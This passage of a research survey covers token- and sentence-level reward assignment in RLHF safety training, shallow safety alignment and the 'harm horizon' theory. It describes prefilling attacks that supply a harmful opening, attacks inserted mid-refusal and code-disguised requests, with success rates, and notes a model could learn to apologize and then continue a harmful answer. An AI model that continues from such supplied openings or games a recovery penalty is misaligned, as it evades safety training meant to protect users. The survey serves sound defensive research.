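Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the reward model's attention weights to divide its score among the tokens. A transformer-based reward model computes a set of weights for the last token over all the tokens it draws on. Their method, Attention Based Credit, averages these weights over the last layer's attention heads, rescales them to add up to one, and gives each token its share of the final score. This requires almost no extra computation.

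Chan and colleagues present this as potential-based shaping, but their potential includes the finished response's score, which the text so far does not determine when the model samples its tokens at random. The rewards still add up to the original score, so the best policy is unchanged. However, credit can be misplaced when the algorithm judges each sentence only by the rewards from its own position on. Suppose attention gives the four toxic-example sentences shares of 50%, 10%, 30% and 10%. The rewards are then −0.30, −0.06, −0.18 and −0.06, and the third sentence, which caused nearly all the harm, is charged only −0.24. The first sentence's −0.30 also results from what the third one contains, but the algorithm leaves it out of the third sentence's total because it came earlier. Prefix differences avoid this problem because each one depends only on text already written.

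The prefix-difference method for tokens comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*. A reward model reads a response from left to right and has an internal state at every token. Developers normally convert only the last state into a score. RED converts all of them and credits each token with the change:

$$\tilde r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{<t})$$

In the paper's example, a model is asked whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse, and its response receives a score of 0.8. The opening "Yes" gets the largest share of the credit because it determines most of the score.

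On question answering with a LLaMA 7B model, the average reward was 1.46 with ordinary PPO, 3.48 with RED and −0.43 with attention weights. Li and colleagues also tested harmfulness, using a reward model for helpfulness and a "cost" model for harm, and redistributed both scores. They combined the two with either fixed weights or a weight that adjusts during training. The table shows the share of responses that counted as safe in the cost evaluation.

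| Base model | Algorithm | One score per response | RED |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | PPO, fixed weights | 50.3% | 54.9% |
| LLaMA 7B | PPO, adjusting weight | 67.2% | 67.3% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | PPO, fixed weights | 58.2% | 65.3% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | PPO, adjusting weight | 51.6% | 57.3% |
| LLaMA 7B | RLOO, fixed weights | 44.2% | 37.0% |

RLOO, in the last row, compares each response's total reward with the average for the other responses to the same prompt, and normally weights every token by the difference. Redistribution changes the totals only by the prompt-only score, which the comparison removes, so it should have made no difference to RLOO in that form. The drop of seven points must come from how Li and colleagues applied the token rewards or from variation between runs. The PPO gains also call for caution, since none is much larger than seven points. GPT-4 compared the responses with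 those of the starting model, under instructions to put harmlessness first. RED's win rate was 0.5 to 6.5 points higher in three of the PPO pairs and one point lower in the fourth.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that each token's share of the score need not be very accurate. They added random noise to every token's reward, as large as the typical spread of rewards within the response, and adjusted the last reward to keep the total the same. Training still worked better than with a single score at the end.

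### Training the prefix scores

RED relies on prefix scores from a reward model trained to score only finished responses. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested how accurate such scores are by cutting two responses to the same prompt in half and checking whether the first half of the response favoured by the preference data scored higher. With standard reward models, it did 48% to 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. On complete responses, the same models scored the favoured response higher 84% to 94% of the time.

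Nikulkov's remedy, temporally coherent reward modeling, adds two terms to the usual training loss. One penalizes the squared gap between each prefix score and the final score:

$$L(x,y) = \sum_{t<T} \big( r(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x,y) \big)^2$$

This term treats the final score as fixed, so it changes only the prefix scores. It is minimized when each prefix score equals the average final score of responses that begin with that prefix. The other term pulls each prefix score towards the next one. On a 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy on half-responses rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while accuracy on full responses stayed at about 93.5%. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, half-response accuracy rose only from 52.3% to 57.6%.

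Such a prefix score is a value estimate. In the toxicity example, the ordinary classifier's scores are 0, 0.05, 0.05, 0.60 and 0.60, while a coherent classifier's would be 0.20, 0.22, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.60. The differences between successive coherent scores are the advantages, so no second network is needed to avoid blaming the first two sentences. The match is only approximate, because the classifier's scores are based on the endings in its training data, while the policy's endings change during training. Nikulkov also found that errors remain, especially for short prefixes.

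So far Nikulkov has used these models to replace PPO's value model, which cut peak memory by 27% and time per training step by 19% without lowering reward scores. Nikulkov leaves for future work both training on the token differences and testing whether they identify harmful words during training.

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, leave the reward model as it is and ask how much the score would change if one token were blank. Replacing the tokens one at a time would take a separate run for each. They estimate all the changes in one forward and one backward pass instead, by multiplying the gradient of the score at each token by the difference between that token's internal representation and a padding token's. They start from a score for each reasoning step, not from a single outcome score. If a step scores $R_s$ and token $i$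 accounts for a share $w_i$ of the total influence in it, the token receives

$$r_i = R_s + \eta\, w_i R_s$$

with $\eta$ normally 0.5. In a bad step with a score of −1, a token with 80% of the influence gets −1.4 and a token with no influence still gets −1. The credits in a 50-token step add up to 50.5 times its score, so the shaping theorem offers no guarantee.

On seven mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 48.0% with an outcome reward alone, 50.6% when each token also got its step's score, and 53.8% with the token shares. Using a weaker step scorer lowered the average from 53.8% to 50.0%, a larger change than the gain from either step scores or token shares.

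The shares use the size of a token's influence and ignore its direction, which would worry a safety team. If a harmful step contains a "never" that made it much less harmful, that word gets one of the heaviest penalties. Wu and colleagues tried a version that accounts for direction and found it slightly worse on mathematics, at 52.6%. They did not test it on harmful text, where the result could differ.

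All these shares measure how a reward model responds to a text, not whether a word caused the harm. Zhang treats such signals as proxies until someone checks them against what the policy writes when it makes a different choice at the same point and continues from there.

### How many responses one score requires

Three recent theoretical results address how much data a learner needs when each response has one label instead of a label for every step. Their conclusions seem to conflict, mostly because their assumptions differ. In all three, $H$ is the number of steps, which could be sentences, reasoning steps or tokens.

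Jia and colleagues find no fundamental gap. They consider a fixed set of $n$ recorded trajectories, each with only its total reward, and assume that this total is a sum of unknown step rewards. The learner picks, from a class of candidates that contains the true one, the step-reward function whose totals best match the data. For any policy $\pi$, the error in its estimated score is at most of the order

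$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\, \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidates and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The coverage coefficient $C(\pi)$ is the largest factor by which $\pi$ reaches some state and action more often than the policy that produced the data. Methods that receive a reward for every step depend on the same coefficient, so using a single label worsens the bound by at most a polynomial factor in $H$. Surprisingly, errors cannot go undetected by cancelling within a trajectory. If many trajectories pass through a state, an error before it and an opposite error after it would show up in trajectories that combine different beginnings and endings.

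In language generation, the state is the entire text so far, so two different openings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, for token-by-token generation, covering states therefore amounts to covering whole responses. If a new policy makes every token of some response 1% more likely than the old one did, $C$ is at least 7 for 200 tokens and about 21,000 for 1,000. The guarantee for step labels depends on the same coefficient, so the comparison between the two kinds of label still holds, but both guarantees are weak for long responses. The bound's polynomial factor also allows the required data to grow with $H^3$, which is nearly 100,000 times larger at 23,000 tokens than at 500.

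Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate more exactly how much extra data trajectory-level labels require, again for recorded data and a total that is a sum of step rewards. When coverage is good, a learner with one label per trajectory of $H$ steps needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. They give an algorithm that achieves this and prove that no algorithm can do better. With step labels, the known minimum is on the order of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, so the two differ by at most a factor of $H$. If each sentence is a step, a learner with one label per 20-sentence response needs up to 20 times as many responses. But each sentence-labelled response needs 20 judgments, so the total number of judgments is about the same.

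This changes when the outcome is not a sum. Ren and Xie prove that if a trajectory of $H$ steps succeeds only when every step succeeds, the worst case needs on the order of $2^H$ trajectories, even with good coverage. That is about a thousand for 10 steps and a trillion for 40. Harmlessness has this form if a response counts as harmless only when every sentence is. But the worst case resembles a combination lock, where nearly every attempt fails and the failures look alike. Learning is much easier for a chatbot whose answers are already mostly harmless, because each harmless answer shows that all its sentences are harmless.

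Emadi's result is the most pessimistic. It treats a response as a chain in which each step partly blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier step. If at most a fraction $\eta$ of the difference survives each step, and the initial difference has size $\Delta^2$, then telling from final outcomes whether step $t$ was good takes at least on the order of

$$n \approx \frac{1}{\eta^{\,H-t}\, \Delta^2}$$

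samples. With $\eta$ at 0.9 and $\Delta^2$ at 0.1, a million outcomes can reach back about 110 steps. With $\eta$ at 0.7 they reach 32. Sampling more responses from the same starting point helps little, since they tend to share mistakes: if their outcomes have a correlation of 0.2, then 500 of them carry as much information as 5 independent ones. Emadi reads the failure of value models on early steps in the same way. When they predict nearly the same value for every early step, they may be making the best of data that contains almost no information about those steps.

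Intermediate labels shorten the distance from each step to the next label. The longest stretch without a label is the limiting one, so even spacing is best if all steps blur the signal equally. In a chain of 200 steps with $\eta$ at 0.9 and $\Delta^2$ at 0.1, 1,000 samples reach back about 43 steps from a label. Four intermediate labels, one every 40 steps, therefore bring every step within range. With a million samples, one label in the middle is enough, so a thousand times as much data replaces three labels. Where some steps blur the signal more than others, the labels should be closer together.

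The exponential decay depends on $\eta$ being below 1, and Emadi notes that nothing fades if different states always lead to different successors. The effect of harmful text on the final score can last or fade. A dangerous instruction stays in the text, so a judge who reads the full response still sees it 100 sentences later. In the toxicity example, the reading stays at 0.60 to the end. The harmfulness score of any response is likewise fixed past its harm horizon, the point after which further text no longer affects the score. But the effect of a friendly opening that makes a dangerous answer slightly more likely passes through every later choice the model makes, and a single score at the end may reveal very little about it.

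## Where in a response its harm is decided

The first few words of a response usually show whether it will be a refusal or a harmful answer. If those words also determine the outcome, a score for the whole response carries almost no information about the words that follow. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) develops this idea into a set of theorems.

### Harm information

Young assumes a judge that gives each finished response a harm score between 0 and 1. For an unfinished response, the conditional expected harm is the average score over everything the current policy might write next:

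$$h_t = \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}(y) \mid x, y_{\le t}]$$

Before the first token, $h_0$ is the policy's average harm on the prompt. After the last one, $h_T$ is the actual score. Each token changes the expectation by

$$\Delta_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$$

If the reward is the negative of harm, this is the advantage from the previous section with its sign reversed. Given the text so far, $\Delta_t$ averages zero, because $h_{t-1}$ is already the average of the values that $h_t$ can take. It follows that changes at different positions are uncorrelated, so their expected squares add up. Young calls the expected square the harm information at position $t$:

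$$I_t = \mathbb{E}[\Delta_t^2], \qquad \sum_t I_t = \text{Var}(\text{Harm})$$

Suppose the first token determines whether the model refuses or complies, the two are equally likely, and every compliant answer is harmful. Expected harm starts at 0.5, then moves to 0 if the model refuses or 1 if it complies. Either way it changes by 0.5, so the harm information is 0.5² = 0.25 at the first token and 0 at every later one.

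Now suppose that a compliant answer is harmful only half the time, and that the second token determines whether it is. Expected harm starts at 0.25, then falls to 0 after a refusal or rises to 0.5 after compliance. Either way it changes by 0.25, so the first token's harm information is 0.25², or 0.0625. The second token changes nothing after a refusal, but after compliance it moves expected harm up or down by 0.5. That squared change is 0.25, and compliance happens half the time, so the second token's harm information is 0.125. These add up to 0.1875, the variance of a score that is 1 in a quarter of cases and 0 in the rest.

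### Zero gradient past the harm horizon

The gradient of expected harm splits into one term per position:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\text{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The covariance, taken over the possible tokens at position $t$, measures whether the tokens that a change in the weights would make more likely also lead to more harm. It is zero if all the possible tokens lead to the same expected harm.

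In the first toy case, suppose one weight controls each choice. The gradient is then 0.25 for the first token and 0 for the second. In the second case, it is 0.125 for both tokens, although the second has twice as much harm information. Harm information only limits the size of the gradient at a position, which is at most proportional to $\sqrt{I_t}$.

The harm horizon is the last position with any harm information. Young proves that the text up to that point determines the harm score and that later positions contribute nothing to the gradient, so longer training or better optimization doesn't help there. The KL penalty keeps the later tokens close to the base model. When the weight $\lambda$ on harm is small, the KL divergence at position $t$ is at most of order $\lambda^2 I_t$, where $I_t$ is the harm information at that position.

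The exact result applies only after a strict horizon. Because language models give every token a nonzero probability, such a horizon exists only where no continuation could change the judge's score. A compliant opening doesn't qualify, because the model could still stop and refuse. If 99% of the continuations are harmful, the later tokens share a remaining variance of 0.0099, compared with as much as 0.25 for an undecided response. These tokens still receive a weak signal. Its ceiling is proportional to the square root of the harm information, so 25 times less information lowers the ceiling only fivefold.

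### Shallow safety alignment

Young set out to explain an earlier experiment. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models on 330 harmful answers that another model had written. The per-token KL divergence between each chat model and its base was much higher over the first few tokens than later, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats this pattern as the norm for current models.

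Opening a response with a few words of refusal can make a model look safe. The Llama 2 chat model began 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues forced the base model to begin with "I cannot", its rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 16.4%. The rate fell to 2.1% when they used "I apologize, but I cannot".

The protection can fail when an attacker supplies the beginning of a harmful answer for the model to continue. The Llama 2 chat model produced harmful text 42.1% of the time when given five such tokens, and 57.0% of the time when given forty.

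These results are consistent with Young's theorem, but they don't show that a response's opening decides whether it is harmful. The theorem averages over text that the policy itself writes, whereas the 330 answers came from a different model. If training cut the chance of compliance in the second toy case from 50% to 1%, the second token would still decide whether a compliant answer is harmful, but its harm information would drop from 0.125 to 0.0025 because the model would so rarely comply. Training would then leave late tokens alone even if they were decisive. Qi and colleagues offer a similar explanation for reinforcement learning: a model that almost always opens with a refusal is almost never penalized for what it would write after a harmful opening.

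### Rival explanations

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, trace the cause to the base model. Once a refusal has begun, the base model can already predict the rest, so training on the later tokens changes it little. They call this tendency to continue a response as it began autoregressive consistency. Their theorem covers imitation of sample refusals and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. If the base model gives each late token a probability above $1-\varepsilon$, the gradients from those tokens are at most proportional to $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$.

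That factor is 0.14 when the next token has a probability of 99%, but 1 when the probability is 50%. In measurements on two Llama models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening. Lyu and colleagues reasonably argue that probabilities around 50% are already high for open-ended text, but the bound rules out very little at that level. The explanation also overlaps with Young's. A token with a probability of 99% can have harm information of at most 0.0099, since the alternatives come up only 1% of the time.

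Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, argue that early tokens receive a stronger training signal because every later prediction depends on them, while late tokens affect only their own terms in the loss. They found that the KL divergence between an aligned Llama model and its base on harmful requests fell from about 1.8 at early positions to 0.5 at late ones. They use "base-favored tokens", to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does, as a marker of incomplete learning.

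The presence of base-favored tokens, which the base model rates as more likely than the trained model does, is a weaker marker than it looks. Probabilities add up to one, so any two models that differ will each favor some tokens over the other. Most of the base-favored tokens found were punctuation and formatting. Still, penalizing these tokens during generation cut the success rate of attacks that supply the opening of the response from 47.5% to 0.2%, and a version built into training cut it from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama 3.1 8B. These results show that a remedy can work at late positions, but they don't explain why ordinary training had left those positions unchanged.

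KL divergence is concentrated early in training on mathematics as well as on harm, even though a mathematical solution can go wrong at any point. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compares models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and finds that the KL divergence is largest at the opening of the response and drops sharply afterwards.

Small average differences late in a response can matter a great deal. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, let a base model write solutions to 120 competition problems and swapped in the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. The swaps occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the accuracy gained in training. Forcing only the opening word recovered 35% of that gain, and the later swaps added another 56%. A plot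 of average KL by position would barely show these few late choices.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports that the tokens reinforcement learning barely changed were mostly ones where the model had little uncertainty, while larger changes clustered where uncertainty was higher. This favours an explanation based on uncertainty over one based on position alone. It doesn't help choose between Young's explanation and that of Lyu and colleagues, because both imply little change where the next token is nearly certain.

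A cleaner test would place a choice at, say, token 200 of a response and vary whether the choice decides the harm score and whether the base model is uncertain about the choice. The three accounts then predict different training signals at that token.

| Choice at token 200 | Harm information | Autoregressive consistency | Incomplete learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides harm, base model uncertain | Strong | Strong | Weak |
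| Decides harm, base model nearly certain | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Irrelevant to harm, base model uncertain | None on average | Can be strong | Weak |

Young proposes another test, which measures both the KL and the probability of refusing at each position. All positions in a transformer share the same weights, so training aimed at early tokens also shifts late ones, and some late KL is expected. Past the horizon, though, these shifts should be unrelated to harm, so an aligned model partway through a harmful answer should be no more likely than its base model to break off and refuse. The test would check this prediction and show whether late KL is evidence of deeper safety.

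A result from Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) complicates Young's conclusion that deep alignment requires a different objective. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, they kept the DPO loss but sorted the training pairs from easy to hard, split them into three stages, and reset the reference model to the current model after each stage. Between positions 20 and 100 of unsafe responses, training lowered the log-probability of each token by an average of 9.0 with their method, compared with 3.3 with standard DPO. On Qwen3-8B, attacks that supplied a harmful opening succeeded 23.5% of the time, down from 60.0%.

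Two features of the method may reconcile this with the theorem. DPO trains on complete rejected responses, so its updates reach late harmful tokens that the policy would seldom generate. Resetting the reference model also lets the policy drift further from its starting point, which in effect changes the objective.

### Can finer rewards move learning past the horizon?

Young does not discuss reward redistribution, but the theorem implies that redistribution cannot by itself make training reach past the horizon. The expected gradient at a position depends only on how the expected total score varies with the token chosen there, and dividing the same total among the tokens does not change that. Redistribution can still reduce noise, as the previous section explained.

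In the toxicity example, prefix differences gave the fourth sentence a reward of zero, while attention weights assigned it a tenth of the penalty. That share does not mean a better fourth sentence would have improved the score.

New judgments of each sentence can move the horizon to the end of the answer. If each harmful sentence subtracts a point, the fourth sentence affects the total even after a harmful third one. But a single whole-response score that counted the harmful sentences would have the same total and therefore the same expected gradient. The horizon moves because the reward now measures how much harm there is, rather than whether there is any, and a judge can make that change at any granularity.

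Starting responses from a supplied opening can also strengthen the signal for later tokens. In the toy case with 1% compliance, the gradient for the second token is 0.0025. If training always starts just after a compliant first token, the gradient is 0.25, a hundred times larger, even though the judge is the same and still gives one score per response. This works only if the score still depends on the later tokens. If the judge would fail the response for its supplied opening alone, the later tokens again receive no signal.

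### Training the model to recover

Young's own remedy is a recovery penalty. It adds a term to the objective that samples beginnings of harmful answers and, at each position, penalizes the model by the probability that it does not produce a recovery token, such as the first word of a refusal. Past the harm horizon, the best policy then has a simple form. If the base model would recover with probability $p_0$, the trained model does so with probability

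$$p^* = \sigma\big(\text{logit}(p_0) + \mu\gamma^{\,t-1}\big)$$

where $\text{logit}(p_0)$ is the log-odds $\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$, $\mu$ is the strength of the penalty, and $\gamma$, at most 1, makes it fade with position. The penalty simply adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of recovering. With $p_0$ at 1%, $\mu$ at 5 and no fading, recovery rises to 60% at every position. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, it is only 6% by position 100.

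Deep inside a harmful answer, the base model may almost never turn back, so recovery requires a large shift. If $p_0$ is one in a million, the shift must be about 13.8 to reach even odds, which moves the model far from its reference. Young also concedes that breaking off midway can be worse than finishing the answer and adding context. Young derives the penalty but trains no model with it. Since the penalty rewards particular tokens, a model could in principle learn to apologize and then continue the harmful answer.

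Qi and colleagues had already tried something similar with ordinary supervised training. They fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals, half of which came after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The success rate of attacks that supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer then fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and the rate for attacks that supplied forty fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model's general ability hardly changed.

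The reinforcement learning version is Causal GRPO, from Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *From Shallow to Deep*. They offer another diagnosis, that the model loses track of the user's intent after a forced compliant opening. A simple classifier could tell harmful requests from safe ones with over 98% accuracy using Llama 2's internal state at the end of the request, but its accuracy fell close to chance after such an opening. However, they trained the classifier only on states from the end of the request, so the information may have survived in a form the classifier could not detect.

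Their method has two stages:

1. They train a small network, the probe, to map the model's internal state to a vector representing the intent of the request. It sees the same harmful request alone, with a compliant opening, with adversarial text attached, and with part of a harmful answer, and it learns to give all of these the same vector.
2. They start the model from such harmful contexts and sample a group of continuations. Some carry on with the harmful answer and others turn back. GRPO then reinforces the better-scoring ones.

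At each token of the continuation, the penalty is the amount by which the similarity between the current state and the original harmful intent exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$c_t = \max\big(0,\ \text{sim}_t - \tau\big), \qquad R = R_{\text{general}} - \alpha \sum_t c_t$$

$R_{\text{general}}$ is an ordinary quality score, which stops the model from avoiding penalties by writing nothing. With $\tau$ at 0.2, each token with a similarity of 0.7 adds a penalty of 0.5. A continuation that stops producing such tokens after 5 accumulates a penalty of 2.5, and one that produces 100 accumulates 50, before weighting by $\alpha$, whereas a pass-or-fail judge might fail both.

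Zhou and colleagues judge each token, but they sum the penalties and give GRPO one number per continuation. Their method thus differs from standard safety training in its starting points and in what it scores, but very little in how it assigns credit. They also want the model's state to retain the harmful intent even during a refusal, which is in tension with a penalty that stops only when the state no longer resembles that intent.

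The table shows how often attacks succeeded on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. The "before" figures are for versions with ordinary safety or instruction training.

| Model | Supplied opening, before | Supplied opening, after | Request disguised as code, before | Request disguised as code, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 27.1% | 0% | 80.2% | 25.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.2% | 0% | 96.4% | 24.5% |
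| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.6% | 0% | 93.3% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.4% | 0% | 74.6% | 25.4% |

The method works best on the kind of attack it trains against, and about a quarter of the disguised requests still succeed. Scores on mathematics, coding and truthfulness changed by less than four points in either direction, but none of these tests measures refusals of harmless requests. Setting $\alpha$ to zero left the models much more vulnerable, but that removes the harm signal altogether. It is hard to tell how much the accumulating penalty contributes without a run that combines the harmful starting points with an ordinary whole-response safety score.

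Training on harmful openings doesn't protect every position in a response either. Lyu and colleagues tested a Llama 2 model that had learned to recover from harmful openings of 50 tokens. Attacks with an opening of that length succeeded 9.0% of the time, but attacks that placed the same amount of harmful text partway through a refusal succeeded 22.3% of the time. Training on harmful text inserted at positions throughout the refusal cut the success rate of mid-refusal attacks to 3.4% and left the rate for opening attacks about the same, at 11.0%.

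### Long, mixed answers

The case for an early horizon is strongest when the model has to choose between refusing and complying. But many real answers mix harmless material with a few dangerous details. If an answer has 20 sentences, each with an independent 3% chance of being dangerous, and a judge fails the whole answer when any sentence is dangerous, about 46% of such answers fail. The harm information rises slowly from about 0.009 for the first sentence to 0.016 for the last, so there is no early horizon, and a whole-response score gives every sentence a noisy signal.

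In actual harmful responses, the harmful text is spread out. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, labelled about 29,000 responses sentence by sentence. The harmful responses averaged about 21 sentences, 46% of them harmful, and harmful words appeared roughly evenly from beginning to end. *Kelp* (2025) finds that the first harmful word appears within the first ten tokens in only 1.25% of samples.

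A response's harm can be decided long before it appears. If a model that has written "Sure" nearly always goes on to give dangerous instructions, expected harm jumps at that word, even if the first dangerous detail comes 100 tokens later. Li and colleagues trained a monitor that reads a response as the model writes it. After seeing 18% of the tokens on average, it matched classifiers that read the whole text, scoring above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

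This is weaker evidence for an early horizon than it appears, because the monitor also receives the prompt. Nearly all the harmful responses in the data answered harmful prompts, and most of the harmless ones answered harmless prompts, so the monitor could partly predict the verdict before the response began. Harm information concerns only what remains uncertain once the prompt is known.

Monitors can also judge a response too early. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), human annotators marked the first unsafe token in 300 responses. Two monitors trained on token labels, one of them Li and colleagues', tended to flag responses before that token, which the paper attributes partly to a reliance on keywords. Stopping early may be correct if the harm was already inevitable, but not if the answer could still have been harmless. The difference matters for training because the theorem concerns harm as the reward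 model scores it. If a reward model fails any answer containing an alarming word, it creates a horizon at that word, even when the rest of the answer is harmless.

Measuring the horizon directly would mean stopping a response after each sentence, having the model write many continuations, and judging them all. *ShallowDefend* describes a related intervention on a model trained to write an explicit safety assessment and decision before it replies. Overwriting the decision could make the reply more or less safe. The decision does steer the reply in that design, but the developers had built the model to commit to a decision at that point.

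## Scoring sentences, edits and single tokens

Redistributing a whole-response score can reduce noise, but it adds no information about which part was harmful. In 2023 and 2024 researchers began to collect or generate new judgments of the parts, first for sentences and then for single tokens. Since 2025 several groups have argued that tokens are too small to judge and have moved back to larger units.

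### A reward at the end of each sentence

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, made the reward finer in two ways. They gave a reward after each segment of the response instead of only at the end, and they trained a separate reward model for each type of error. With $K$ reward models, the token at position $t$ receives

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}[t = T_j^k]\; w_k R_k(x,y,j)\; -\; \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

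Reward model $k$, with weight $w_k$, splits the response into $L_k$ segments and gives segment $j$ the score $R_k(x,y,j)$. The term $\mathbb{1}[t = T_j^k]$ is 1 if token $t$ is the last in segment $j$ and 0 otherwise, so each score is applied only at the end of its segment. The second part of the formula is the usual KL penalty, which applies to every token. With one reward model and one segment, the formula reduces to an ordinary whole-response reward.

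The first experiment covered only one type of error, toxicity. GPT-2 large, an OpenAI model from 2019, continued prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 web sentences that tend to provoke toxic text. The reward came from Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, which scored only the finished text in one version and the text after every sentence in the other. In the second version, each sentence's reward was the drop in toxicity since the previous score, as in the earlier four-sentence example.

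| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, untrained | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| DExperts | 0.136 | 22.83 |
| One reward per response | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| One reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

The toxicity figure is the highest Perspective score among four continuations of a prompt, averaged over all prompts. Both reinforcement learning results are averages of three runs. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger GPT-2 model predicts the text, so lower values suggest more fluent writing. DExperts is an older method that steers word choice during generation, without reinforcement learning.

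Because the intermediate readings cancel, both versions have the same goal, but toxicity fell much faster with sentence rewards. The value model was the smallest GPT-2, far smaller than the policy, and its weakness may have left more room for this gain.

The comparison is flawed, though, because Wu and colleagues tuned the two versions separately and ended up with a KL weight of 0.3 for the whole-response reward and 0.1 for the sentence rewards. They also found that a higher KL weight makes the text more fluent but more toxic, so the lower weight may explain part of the drop in toxicity. It can't explain the better fluency, because a lower weight should make the text less fluent.

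I would be more careful about applying the result to current chatbots, because the study used Perspective both to train the models and to grade them, and it limited outputs to 48 tokens, roughly two or three sentences.

### Three kinds of error in one answer

The second experiment did add new judgments. A T5 model answered ambiguous factual questions from supplied passages, and paid annotators marked the errors in its answers. Each type of error had its own unit:

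- Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence: a reward of +1 or −1 for every sub-sentence, split at commas and semicolons.
- False or unverifiable statements: +1 or −1 for every sentence.
- Missing information: one number for the whole answer, from a reward model trained on comparisons.

Wu and colleagues chose these units after checking how well people agreed. Two annotators marked each of 300 answers. They seldom picked the same boundaries for a faulty span, but for the first type of error they agreed on 83% of sub-sentences, and for factual errors they agreed on 92% of sentences. They agreed on whether an answer was complete 85% of the time. About half the sub-sentences in the training data were faulty, so random guessing would have produced only about 50% agreement on them.

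Low agreement on exact boundaries is a reason for caution about collecting a human label for every token, though it doesn't prove that people can't judge single words, since two spans that differ by one word count as a mismatch. Wu and colleagues discarded marks of the first type on spans shorter than five words because most of them carried little information or came from overly strict annotators.

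They compared the three rewards with an ordinary whole-response reward, which they trained on the same annotators' preferences between answers.

| Training | Sub-sentences without relevance errors | Sentences without factual errors | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.05 |
| One preference score | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.10 |
| Three separate rewards | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |

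These figures come from the same reward models that trained the last version, which gives that version an advantage. Human annotators also found it more factual than the version with one preference score. They judged its answers more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with the rest tied. It was only slightly ahead on overall quality, winning on 61 of 200 questions, losing on 49 and tying on 90.

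It is hard to say how much of this comes from granularity, because the reward models also differed in accuracy and in what they judged. The preference reward model picked the better of two answers only 57.2% of the time, while the three specialised models were right 70% to 78% of the time on their own tasks. Wu and colleagues did not run a cleaner test that added the same three judgments into one score at the end of the answer.

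Removing the factuality reward while keeping the other two reduced the share of sentences without factual errors from 82.5% to 64.0% on development questions, below the 73.5% measured before reinforcement learning. The model had learned to answer without using the passages, and it made things up.

Adding up segment scores can also reward a falsehood. The main experiment used weights of 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for facts. A true, relevant sentence with one comma earns 0.3 for each half and 0.5 for its facts, or 1.1 in total. If the sentence is relevant but false, it earns 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. That is much less than the truth earns, but more than the zero for leaving the sentence out. Wu and colleagues trained models with three different relevance weights:

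| Relevance weight | Net reward for a false but relevant sentence with one comma | Sentences without factual errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.1 | 86.0% |
| 0.3 | +0.1 | 81.6% |
| 0.4 | +0.3 | 76.0% |

The results fit this arithmetic, but Wu and colleagues argue instead that a strong relevance reward discourages the model from drawing on the passages for background, which leads to more errors. Either way, a safety team that rewards helpfulness sentence by sentence needs a harm penalty larger than the highest reward a harmful sentence can receive. Newer work on false statements scores spans with probes, small classifiers that take the model's internal state as input, so it needs no annotator during training.

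### Token rewards from minimal edits

Researchers can get token labels without human annotators by having a model correct a response and checking which words it changes. Chen, Zhou and colleagues built a rewriter to do this in their method RLMEC (Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint). They gave Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, a question, a correct solution and a wrong one. Claude 2 found the first faulty step and corrected the wrong solution from there with as few changes as possible. They then trained a smaller model on these examples to both find the faulty step and correct the solution.

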